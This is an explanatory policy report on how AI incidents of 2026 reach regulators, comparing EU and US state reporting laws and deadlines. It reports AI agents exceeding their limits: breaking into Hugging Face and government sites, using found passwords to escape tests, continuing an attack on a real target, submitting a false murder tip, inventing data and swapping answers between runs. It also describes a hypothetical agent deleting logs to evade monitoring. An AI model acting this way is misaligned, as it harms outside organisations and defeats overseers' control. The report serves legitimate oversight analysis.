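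The results do not show that companies broke the law. Alphabet and Meta account for 167 of the 307 incidents, and a single chatbot error is unlikely to matter to investors in companies of that size. Chincholikar and Chawla make no claim about whether any incident was important enough to require disclosure. They left out press releases, earnings calls and company blogs, where the companies may have been more open.

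Every incident in the sample was already public, so the study can't show how much companies keep to themselves. The sample also excludes 243 incidents at private companies, a group that would have included Anthropic, which filed for a stock market listing only in October 2026.

The main result looks solid within those limits. The researchers read every relevant filing for 40 incidents and found no missed disclosures. A sample of that size can't rule out a miss rate of up to about 7%, but even then roughly nine in ten incidents would have no specific or legal disclosure. The evidence that severe incidents are disclosed more often is much weaker. Specific or legal disclosures covered two of 42 severe incidents and four of 215 limited ones, and with so few cases the difference could easily be chance. A regulator that relied on these filings would miss nearly all the incidents and would often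 learn more from newspapers.

### OpenAI's six and twelve business days

A developer can also promise to disclose findings voluntarily. On 16 September 2026, ten days after the news coverage of the wiki, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six reports on its own models. The framework is a procedure for tracking, investigating and disclosing misalignment, meaning cases where the goals or actions of a model or agent diverge from what people intend.

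In one example of a qualifying event, a model searched public code repositories for leaked credentials and then invented earnings data when it couldn't find the real figures. In another, models used an internal software store as a message board to swap answers between training runs that should have been separate. An event can apparently qualify before anyone has shown that it caused harm, and OpenAI says it leans towards disclosure when the significance is uncertain.

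Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents*, describe the procedure. Any employee can flag a suspected case. Safety and alignment teams review it and place it on one of three tracks:

- Cases ready for disclosure: OpenAI publishes a report within six business days.
- Cases that need a minor investigation: it publishes within 12 business days.
- Cases that need a larger investigation, generally complex ones involving other organisations: these take longer, though OpenAI may issue an initial notice first.

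Employees who think the company should disclose a case but are overruled can take it to senior leadership. Legal and security obligations can delay disclosure of the details on any track.

If OpenAI meets its targets of six and twelve business days, a little over one and two weeks, the disclosure lag for simple cases will be short, and regulators in every country will get the reports at once because they are public. That would be a real improvement on the wiki episode.

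The most serious cases benefit least, because a break-in at another company would probably fall on the third track, which has no fixed deadline. OpenAI also decides what counts as misalignment, which track a case belongs on and whether a legal obligation justifies delay, and no outsider can overrule it. The furniture shop's leak might not qualify if the fault lay in the shop's settings. Kai Chen, a research lead on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that the company was acting voluntarily because the industry had no explicit disclosure standards.

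The targets, like the crash-reporting deadline for carmakers, do nothing about late detection. OpenAI said it had observed the six cases in the previous six months, but Fried and Sabin date the earliest to October. If both are right, at least four and a half months passed before the company noticed that case, and more than ten before the public heard of it.

### How far the comparison with tobacco and oil holds

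Tobacco and fossil fuel companies held evidence of harm for decades. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), requested by the state's governor, uses both industries as warnings.

By the 1950s, independent researchers had strong evidence that smoking caused lung cancer. The tobacco companies' own research confirmed it, but in public they stressed uncertainty and paid for studies that would keep the question open. The first federal rule, in 1966, required a one-line warning on cigarette packets that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". Lawsuits eventually exposed the companies' internal documents. In a 1998 settlement, the companies agreed to pay an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over 25 years.

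The oil industry had good forecasts early on. A 1968 report for its main US trade association linked rising carbon dioxide to melting ice caps and rising seas. Researchers at ExxonMobil later projected global warming with an accuracy of 63% to 83%, while the company publicly called such projections speculative.

Bommasani and colleagues conclude that governments should require transparency early and have independent experts check what companies say. They say they are not claiming that AI companies share the motives of tobacco or oil companies, and they note that many AI developers have called for transparency and published safety frameworks.

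The comparison with tobacco holds best for incentives. Like a tobacco company, an AI developer knows more about its product than anyone outside and loses money if the product gets a bad reputation. Tobacco companies eventually owed far more in legal liability because they had concealed the harm for decades. That may not persuade a manager to disclose problems if they expect to leave before the lawsuits begin.

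It is less convincing as a story about secret evidence. In both industries, the companies' private findings largely agreed with what independent scientists had already published. Epidemiologists could link smoking to deaths without the tobacco companies' files, but governments still took more than a decade to require even a weak warning. Much of the delay therefore came after the evidence was public, when the companies spent money casting doubt on it. Publishing more AI findings would not by itself prevent AI companies from doing the same.

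Outsiders may depend more heavily on the company with AI. They can test a model that is on sale, but they can't study millions of private conversations to see, for example, how often the model encourages self-harm. If the developer keeps that evidence to itself, there may be no independent source for it.

The cases also differ in what the companies knew. Tobacco and oil executives had the evidence and denied it, so a duty to publish internal research would have exposed them. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI did not notice the break-in for several weeks, so it had nothing to disclose during that time.

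## What do the reporting laws require, and what falls outside them?

A company can keep a finding to itself unless a law requires it to report. Five sets of rules written for AI include such a requirement, two in the EU and three in US states. As of early December 2026, only the EU and California rules are in force, and the reporting duties in New York and Illinois begin on 1 January 2027. All five place the main duty on the company that built the system or model, and each sets a reporting threshold, which is how severe an event must be before the law requires a report.

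### High-risk systems in the EU

The AI Act classes certain uses of AI as high-risk, such as screening job applicants or assessing whether someone can repay a loan. Under *Article 73* of the EU AI Act, the provider of such a system must report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products, in the country where it happened. A serious incident is a malfunction or other event that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four outcomes:

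- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The provider must report as soon as it has established that its system caused, or probably caused, the incident, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of it. The limit is 10 days for a death, and 2 days for disrupted infrastructure or an infringement that harms people in several countries. A provider that is still looking for the cause can send an incomplete report first. The limits can also run from the day the deployer becomes aware of the incident, which may be before the provider hears of it.

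After reporting, the provider must investigate, assess the risk and correct the fault. It must tell the authority before altering the system in a way that could obscure the cause.

The furniture shop's email agent is not a high-risk system, so its leak would be reported only to the data protection authority. Injuries from AI in medical devices also fall outside Article 73, because device makers already report them under medical device law. Under Article 73, device makers report only breaches of fundamental rights.

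### What the EU postponed in 2026

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act, partly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postpones the main rules for high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as lifts and toys, the new date is 2 August 2028.

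The regulation does not postpone Article 73, so the duty to report has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But the duty may not yet cover any systems, because the regulation does postpone Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk. A provider could argue that no system legally counts as high-risk until December 2027. The counterargument is that lawmakers listed the postponed sections precisely and left out Article 73. The provider's argument seems stronger, since a duty on high-risk systems is hard to enforce without a definition of them. The regulation also postpones deployers' duty under Article 26 to tell the provider about serious incidents.

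Official guidance has not settled the matter. As of July 2026, the Commission had not published the final version of its September 2025 draft, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

If a high-risk system is already on the market when the rules start, the Act covers it only if its design later changes significantly. A hiring tool launched in 2026 and never redesigned could therefore stay exempt indefinitely, unless it is intended for public authorities, in which case it must comply by August 2030.

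The amendments also changed who receives some reports. If one company builds both a general-purpose model and the high-risk system that runs on it, its reports will usually go to the AI Office. Reports on high-risk systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines will usually go there too. The AI Office must then promptly inform the national authority where the provider is based.

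### The most capable general-purpose models in the EU

Article 55 of the AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", usually those that took more than 10^25 computing operations to train. Their developers must track and document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay". The 2026 amendments left this duty in place.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, turns "without undue delay" into days. A developer that has signed it must send a first report within:

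- two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model or a cyberattack
- ten days for a death
- 15 days for other serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights

The deadline runs from the day the developer becomes aware that its model was involved. Until the incident is resolved, the developer must send an update at least every four weeks. It must then send a final report within 60 days of the resolution.

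Developers don't have to sign the code. In its 2026 amendments, the European Union described such codes as having "limited legal effect" and noted that following one does not create a legal presumption of compliance. The five-day category, which covers cybersecurity breaches, matters most for early warning because a breach can be serious before it has hurt anybody. But the Act's list of four outcomes doesn't mention cybersecurity breaches, so a developer that hasn't signed could argue that it doesn't have to report one.

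### Three American laws with one definition

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 and became the template for laws in New York and Illinois. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, after the legislature agreed to clarify it. She signed the amendments, which align the act with California's law, on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with a law largely modelled on the other two, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

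All three cover "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's usual threshold. A company whose model reaches the same abilities with less computing power does not have to report anything. California's Department of Technology must advise the legislature every year, starting by 1 January 2027, on whether to update this definition.

Developers must report a "critical safety incident", which the three laws define in nearly identical words. The text of the Californian law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an archive of AI laws, gives four alternatives:

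- Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or altering or copying them without permission, if this "results in death or bodily injury". The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, so whoever copies them has the model.
- "Harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk".
- "Loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury".
- A model's use of "deceptive techniques" against its own developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

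These laws require developers to report stolen weights or loss of control only if someone is hurt as a result. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of the most capable American model and nobody was hurt, the developer would not have to report the theft under these laws. The EU code would require a report within five days.

The threshold for catastrophic risk is much higher. The term means a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. An autonomous cyberattack that caused $900 million of damage and no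 injuries would not qualify. A suicide like Sewell Setzer's probably wouldn't either, because it is a single death and a chatbot that talks to a user as designed is not evading control.

Only the rule on deception can apply before anyone has been harmed. It applies only if the model deceives its own developer, not just a customer, and the deception increases the risk of catastrophe.

### When the deadline starts

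California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident after "discovering" it. New York gives them 72 hours from determining that an incident has occurred, or from learning enough facts to reasonably believe that one has. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* does not say which applies if the two dates differ. The sensible reading is the earlier date, but a slow developer might argue for the later one. The Senate's version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* avoids this problem by counting only from reasonable belief.

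If a developer has enough facts for a reasonable belief on day 14 and finishes confirming them on day 24, its report to Illinois is due on day 17, and so is its report to New York on the stricter reading. Its report to California is due on day 29 if "discovering" means forming a reasonable belief, or on day 39 if it means confirmation. The newer offices in Illinois and New York could therefore receive the same facts 12 to 22 days before California does.

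All three laws shorten the limit to 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The report then goes to whichever authority is appropriate to the danger, such as the police. The 24-hour limit applies only to events that meet one of the four definitions of a critical safety incident, so other dangerous situations have no deadline, however urgent they are.

| | EU, Article 73 | EU, Article 55 and code | California | New York | Illinois |
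|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Provider of a high-risk system | Developer of a general-purpose model with systemic risk | Developer of a frontier model | Developer of a frontier model | Developer of a frontier model |
| Trigger | One of four serious outcomes | The same outcomes; the code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident |
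| Deadline and its start | 2, 10 or 15 days after provider or deployer becomes aware | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days after developer learns its model was involved | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if danger is imminent | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief; 24 hours if danger is imminent | 72 hours from reasonable belief; 24 hours if danger is imminent |
| Who receives it | National market surveillance authority, or AI Office for some systems | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | State emergency agency and attorney general |
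| Who else may see it | European Commission; rights bodies if fundamental rights are involved | National authorities, under confidentiality rules | Legislature, governor, federal government, state agencies | Other government bodies | Legislature, governor, federal government, state agencies |
| What the recipient must do | Take "appropriate measures" within seven days; notify the Commission | No specific duty | Review it; publish annual summary from 2027 | Review it; publish annual summary from 2028 | Review it; publish annual summary from 2029 |

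### A near miss that harms nobody

The thresholds matter most for near misses. In an invented example, a large developer is testing an unreleased agent on a routine programming task. The agent finds a password left in a file, uses it to get out of the test environment and logs in to a water company's control system, where it tries to change the dose of a treatment chemical. A manual lock at the plant blocks the command, so the water stays safe and nobody is hurt. An engineer at the developer notices the log entries two days later.

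Article 73 does not apply. The developer has not put the agent on the market as a high-risk system, and the blocked command led to none of the four outcomes.

Under Article 55 and the code, the developer should probably report within five days, because its model broke into another organisation's network. To avoid reporting, it could dispute that a break-in that caused no damage was "serious", or argue that the Act doesn't yet cover a model it hasn't released. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the real break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face was reportable under EU law, but future incidents may not be.

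In California the developer doesn't have to report this, because it meets none of the four definitions of a reportable incident. Nobody took the weights, and no catastrophe occurred. The developer lost control of the model, but nobody was injured. The agent used a password it had found and did not deceive its developer.

The answer could be the opposite if the agent had deleted log entries to hide its actions, because it would then have used deception against its developer's monitoring. The exception for tests designed to elicit deception would not apply, since this test was about programming. The episode would still have to demonstrate a materially increased risk of catastrophe. An attempt to change the chemicals in a town's water could well do so, but the developer makes that judgement first and has reasons to conclude otherwise.

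The outcome would be the same in New York and Illinois, which use the same definition. New York's original bill also covered incidents that provided "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", as the law firm Willkie (2025) noted. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* lists the "critical failure of any technical or administrative controls" among the events that could qualify. An agent that escaped its test environment and gained access to a water plant's systems would very likely have met both conditions. The amendments removed this wording and cut the maximum fines from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

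The near miss could still reach the American offices by slower routes. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must send each state a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, normally every three months. If the developer assesses the water incident and counts testing as internal use, the summary might mention it within a quarter. But the laws do not require the summary to list individual events. A Californian developer can also choose another reasonable schedule, while New York's office has to agree to any change. In Illinois, an independent auditor will check each large developer's compliance every year from 2028 and might find the incident.

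The water company could also report the incident itself, since all three states let members of the public report critical safety incidents. But officials may ignore those reports, while they must review the ones developers file. The company would also have to work out that an AI model was responsible for the login.

If the agent had tried the same thing on a copy of a control system inside the developer's own network, probably none of the five regimes would require an incident report. A safety researcher might find the attempt just as alarming, because the agent's behaviour would be the same.

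### Why a reporting deadline sets none for deciding

A reporting deadline binds the company and limits only the disclosure lag. The three state laws require officials to review each report, but they set no date for finishing and don't require any action afterward. California's office may pass a report to the legislature, the governor, federal officials or other state agencies, but it doesn't have to. The reporting sections don't let the recipient order a developer to change or withdraw a model.

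A small difference in wording suggests that the laws require little of the agencies that receive reports. California's legislature declared that timely reports let the government "monitor, assess, and respond effectively", while New York's adopted nearly the same sentence but kept only "monitor effectively". New York's Department of Financial Services has broad powers to make and enforce rules under the act, though, so it could later set its own timetable. Large developers must also give the department the names of three contacts, which should make follow-up questions quicker.

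Legislators have a practical reason to treat the two deadlines differently. An official needs only two dates to show that a company reported late, but has to know what caused the incident, whether it could happen again and which legal power applies before deciding what to do about it. A first report in the three states need contain little more than the date, the reason the incident qualifies and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. Cutting a 15-day limit to 72 hours saves at most 12 days, and it would not have shortened the 851-day decision lag in the Autopilot case.

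Article 73 is an exception because it requires the national authority to take "appropriate measures" within seven days of receiving a report. These measures come from the EU's general product safety rules, which allow an authority to ban, withdraw or recall a product that poses a serious risk. On paper, this is the shortest decision deadline in the five regimes.

The seven-day deadline for authorities to act may prove weaker than it looks. After seven days the authority may have only an incomplete first report, too little to justify a recall. Article 73 doesn't specify what happens if the authority misses the deadline. It also requires authorities to tell the Commission about serious incidents "whether or not they have taken action", so the drafters evidently expected that some reports would lead to none. Since few systems, if any, are legally high-risk before December 2027, there is no record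 yet of how authorities respond within the deadline.

Other EU deadlines are far longer. If a national authority suspects that a company has broken the rules with a system the AI Office supervises, it can ask the office to step in. The office then has up to four months to say whether it will use its powers. If it investigates, it must send the company its preliminary findings before it can rule against the company, and the amendments set no deadline for the findings or the ruling. The only limit is that the office's power to penalise an infringement expires after five years.

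### Confidential reports and annual summaries

SB 53 exempts incident reports, quarterly summaries of internal risks and employees' whistleblower reports from California's public records law, so a journalist or a rival developer can't request them. Before the state shares an incident report with another part of government, it must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. New York's office may weigh the same risks but doesn't have to. Neither state's exemption stops a developer from publishing its own report.

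The public gets an anonymised, aggregated summary each year. California's first is due from 1 January 2027. An incident that the office reviews in early January 2027 could go unreported to the public for almost a year, until the next summary. In Illinois, where reporting starts in January 2027 and the first summary is due by January 2029, the delay could be nearly two years. If developers release a new model every five months, as in the earlier estimate, the evidence would be more than two model generations old in California and almost five in Illinois.

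Aggregating the reports could remove much of the remaining information. Few companies train models above the threshold, and the definition is narrow, so there might be only one or two reports a year. Officials would struggle to describe a single incident usefully without revealing whose model was involved.

### How narrow and how secret the rules should be

Lawmakers partly had to accept narrow rules to get any enacted. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a broader safety bill, in 2024. An analysis for the California State Assembly describes SB 53 as "much narrower than its predecessor" and as "a very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* presents the law as a way to build the evidence for later regulation without halting the development of a valuable technology. Narrow rules can also be clearer. In her memorandum on the original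 RAISE Act, Hochul objected that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". A developer can check fairly easily whether somebody died, but people can disagree about what counts as "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk".

A low threshold can also overwhelm officials with reports. About half the crashes in NHTSA's main Autopilot review turned out to be useless as evidence. But carmakers sell millions of cars, while the computing threshold limits AI reporting to a few frontier developers. A lower severity threshold would therefore probably add a manageable number of reports, at least if it covered only near misses as serious as the one at the water plant.

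Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) measured SB 53 against ten principles, including safety and accountability, and found only partial or vague alignment. It calls the law "foundational but limited" and questions whether rules centred on disclosure can deal adequately with catastrophic risk. The definition gives some support to that doubt, because developers have to report most incidents only after someone has been hurt, even though the legislature wanted to know when "advanced capabilities emerge" that may threaten the public. The law is also meant to build evidence, and it will do so slowly if it leaves out the most common events.

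There is a better case for keeping reports confidential. Publishing them could encourage copycats, and a developer that expects its report to appear in the press will ask its lawyers to write it. But secrecy also withholds information from people who could use it to protect themselves. Another developer may be running agents with the same weakness, and other water companies may have the same exposed passwords. They can't learn much from an anonymised total published months later. Outsiders also can't tell whether the office acted on a report or just filed it.

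These arguments support keeping the original report confidential more than they support publishing once a year. Officials could remove the developer's name and the technical details and still warn water companies within days, but none of the three state laws requires them to.

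## How did the 2026 incidents with OpenAI and Anthropic agents reach regulators?

In 2026, agents built by OpenAI and Anthropic got into systems belonging to others, including a software platform and several government agencies. The two companies were training or testing most of these agents, or using them for their own research, rather than providing them to customers.

Whether a model is on sale or still being tested matters under product laws, which usually attach duties to something a company has put on the market and rely on withdrawing it as the strongest remedy. A model under test has no customers to complain about it and no sales to stop. Developers also often switch off the safeguards that customers get, so an incident in testing is weaker evidence about the product on sale. The distinction makes no difference to the organisation whose systems an agent enters.

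### Hugging Face: ten days or eight weeks

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, publicly disclosed an intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI had connected it to its own agents. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the fullest chronology and dates the agents' first commands on Hugging Face's servers to 11 July. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert on 19 July. The company linked the break-in to its agents the next day, and on 21 July it notified Hugging Face and told the public.

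By OpenAI's timeline, the company took eight days to notice the break-in and another two to tell anyone. According to Wheatley, however, OpenAI learned of it from Hugging Face several weeks after it happened. OpenAI's account includes exact dates, and the company says outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, helped validate its understanding of the incident, but OpenAI is still describing its own performance.

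The short lags also depend on counting from 11 July. In late May, one of OpenAI's internal teams had seen agents exchanging unauthorised messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 5 July the company opened a security incident after heavy agent activity caused an outage, but the leaders handling it did not know about the messages. They fixed the problems they knew about and let the tests resume. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings. OpenAI largely agrees, conceding that it was weak at escalating early signs and that, in hindsight, some should have triggered an earlier response.

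The announcement came eight weeks after 26 May, the date OpenAI gives for the first unintended internet access. Someone inside the company had noticed the behaviour by the end of May, so most of that time counts as disclosure lag, even though the break-in had not happened by then and nobody was deliberately hiding it. A strict reporting deadline might not have helped, because no law clearly required a report on what the team saw in May, but an internal OpenAI rule about whom to call might have.

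The public statement of 21 July left a lot out. Fortune (2026) reported three days later that AI executives were demanding more details and that OpenAI had promised a technical report without giving a date. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, called for "mandatory disclosure of security incidents", according to The National (2026). The technical report came out on 26 August, 36 days after the statement. METR and Redwood Research, two groups that study AI risks, published an independent investigation of the models' behaviour the same day.

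OpenAI changed its practices without waiting for an order. It locked away the main model involved, delayed training runs and extended its monitoring to tests like these. It says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity if they can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes.

### The states asked for evidence within weeks

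MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026) reports that by 4 August, two weeks after OpenAI's announcement, 15 state attorneys general led by Iowa's had told the company in writing to keep everything related to the intrusion. Attorneys general can send such a letter without first finding a company at fault, and it protects evidence that the company might otherwise routinely delete.

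The coalition was less careful in its public case. According to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, the states contend that OpenAI "released" an experimental model without adequate safeguards. OpenAI says an internal-only research model drove the incident. The difference could matter in court, because it is harder to claim that a product was defective if nobody could buy or use it.

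Alabama then went further on its own. On 24 August, 34 days after OpenAI's announcement, the state's Attorney General announced a subpoena and accused the company of a "complete lack of oversight and adequate safeguards" (*Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). By comparison, the Federal Trade Commission took 324 days after the first Character.AI lawsuit to send its questions about companion chatbots.

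California said the hack did not meet the reporting threshold in SB 53, its frontier AI law (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). This fits the law's definition, which mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophe. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind both SB 53 and the broader bill that Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed, told Pho that the narrower approach had been a mistake. The case supports him on the reporting threshold, since the year's most prominent AI break-in fell below it, but it doesn't show that the rest of the vetoed bill would have prevented the break-in.

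Despite the threshold, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had opened an investigation by early September. He said his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start", according to *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), in which the trade news site Shopifreaks relays a POLITICO report. He pointed to general state laws on consumer protection, data security and privacy. In 2025 he had cleared OpenAI's restructuring under a binding agreement that included security commitments, so his office probably had less to learn than one with no previous dealings with the company.

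Bonta later subpoenaed OpenAI over a series of incidents (CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*). By 16 November, at most 118 days after OpenAI's announcement, he had sued the company, alleging that a lack of safeguards led to the hack (LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, 2026). That is fast for a state lawsuit over a new technology, but filing it changes nothing at OpenAI until a court rules or the two sides settle.

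### The EU had a notice but not yet the power to enforce

OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office about the Hugging Face incident, but the date of the notice is not public. The code of practice OpenAI had signed requires companies to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. If that period began when OpenAI made the connection, the report would have been due around 25 July.

The AI Office could not use its enforcement powers at that point, because they began only on 2 August. The first sign that it had used them came on 9 October, when Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told the AI Act's scientific panel that the first information requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). One subject of the requests was whether developers run models in environments the models cannot break out of. OpenAI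 and Anthropic were among the recipients. Both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the office judged the documents insufficient.

Up to 80 days passed between OpenAI's announcement and a formal request, and a missing power explains only the first 12. Some of the remaining time was spent reading the documents supplied voluntarily. That was a reasonable first step, because a regulator that skips it may ask the wrong questions, but it added weeks to the delay even though the main facts were already public.

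Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) discusses whether the AI Act covers models that escape from testing. Lawyers quoted by Constantin argue that the Act's research exemption covers testing. Bastians and Herbosch, as the previous section noted, consider the Hugging Face break-in reportable. OpenAI's notice doesn't settle the question, because a company can notify an authority without accepting that it had to. The AI Office evidently believes it can ask about test environments. If a court disagreed, the office would have no powers over a model until it went on sale, even though the developer knows least about what the model will do during testing.

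### Two OpenAI incidents that outsiders found

RubyGems is a public registry of software packages. On 11 September, independent security researchers published an account of OpenAI agents targeting it more than three months earlier, in May, including by trying to exploit a recently discovered security flaw.

A week later, a European Commission spokesperson said the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal report. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* also reports OpenAI's response that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that the company could not confirm the alleged attempts to exploit flaws.

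If OpenAI is right, there was probably no serious incident to report. Even if the researchers are right, a failed attempt may fall below the reporting threshold. Euractiv suggests that OpenAI interprets the reporting duty narrowly, since it reported only the most serious of its known incidents. That is plausible, though two unreported incidents are weak evidence of a policy. The larger problem is that OpenAI, whose conduct is in question, holds the best records, and the office would need them to decide which account is right.

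OpenAI did not report the incident on the German wiki, where its agents had left thousands of posts, to the AI Office either. Reuters reported that OpenAI's leadership had known about it for weeks while the company was dealing with Hugging Face. According to The Next Web, a spokesperson replied that the legal team had not discouraged an investigation.

In its defence, OpenAI says it handled the Hugging Face incident under its playbook for security incidents but treated the wiki incident as another example of misalignment, similar to ones it had already shared. It also says there was no clear standard for reporting such examples. This explanation is credible up to a point, because the EU code's categories don't fit the wiki incident well. But it also means that OpenAI's internal classification determined whether any authority heard about agents acting on a stranger's website. Jacob Steinhardt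 of Transluce, a group that works on AI oversight, argued that developers should meet the standards that apply to other high-risk research.

In early September the Commission warned AI developers to take incident reporting seriously. OpenAI's disclosure framework followed later that month.

### Anthropic searched its own records

OpenAI's July announcement prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own cybersecurity tests for the same kind of problem. Anthropic began the search two days after the announcement and stopped all such tests the same day. It reviewed 141,006 test runs and, on 24 July, identified three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations, the earliest in April. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company notified the organisations on 27 July and published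 its findings on 30 July.

Publication came quickly, six days after discovery, but the earliest case had gone undetected for about three to four months and might never have been found without the search. Anthropic had managed to reach two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything. In the most serious case, the model had got into a database with several hundred rows of real data.

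Anthropic's first search missed some records, which the company found in August while assembling material for METR. They contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) disclosed it on 9 September, more than seven months after the event. By then the company had also scanned about 481 million records and found no further case as serious. Incidents are hard to count across so many records. If a regulator had asked for a complete list in July, Anthropic would have given it an incomplete one, even though the company was trying to find every incident.

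Anthropic argues that these incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values, because it had told the models they were in a simulation. But it acknowledges that one of the three models continued the attack after recognising that its target was real, which is evidence against this view. Another model stopped once it reached the same conclusion about its target. Anthropic cautions that three uncontrolled cases can't show whether newer models behave better.

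The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, found the next problem itself, in tests of Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions that went beyond the scope of the test and affected real people and organisations. The institute published a report on 4 August, and it no longer gives models internet access by default in such tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) followed on 23 October, alongside an independent report.

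The state was running the test in this case, so it did not have to wait for a company. But any order to Anthropic would still have had to come from another body. The case also weakens any assumption that a test is safe simply because a government runs it.

### Visa forms and a false murder tip

On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed another group of incidents in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). The incidents included models submitting forms they should have left alone and obtaining data they had no permission to use. Some of the websites involved belonged to federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic said it had notified each agency and briefed the White House, and that the known cases had "minimal real-world impact".

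In one case, a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a visa form but used the State Department's live site. It submitted one application in May and 19 in August. Anthropic told the department on 8 October, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026). The department processed none of the applications and said nobody had compromised its systems. The harm was small, but the delay is worrying because Anthropic might have prevented the other 19 applications if anyone had caught the first in May.

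The other case involved Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic had asked to invent and carry out example tasks on random web pages. On 18 July it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and used the tip form to claim that it recalled seeing someone near the scene who matched the description, although the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) relays press reports that Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. Anthropic says it told them on 8 October, as soon as its technical review was complete.

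The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" the tip unacceptable. Detection took 72 days and reporting took nine or ten. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police had the tip in their records all along, but their system had marked it as spam, and they did not know about it until Anthropic called. The spam marking was lucky for the investigators, but it also meant that the police had no way to raise the alarm.

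The delay of nine or ten days is harder to excuse than it looks, because the police needed only the date and text of the tip to disregard it, and Anthropic could have sent those on the first day. Anthropic wanted to understand the event before describing it, which is a fair reason to delay a technical report but not to delay telling the police.

Anthropic maintains that the model was producing example content, not trying to mislead anyone to achieve a goal. The company cut off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring catches such behaviour. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, a former head of the US government's AI testing centre, welcomed the voluntary disclosure but said it showed the need for independent verification. That need applies to all of Anthropic's figures here, because only Anthropic could run the searches that produced them.

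### Washington's demand for immediate disclosure

The federal government responded within a day of the State Department learning about the visa forms. On 9 October the White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force ("super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI), said that companies must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and remedy any harm. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) first reported the demand in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*. Gold (2026) reported in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* that, according to a State Department spokesman, the visa incident had prompted it.

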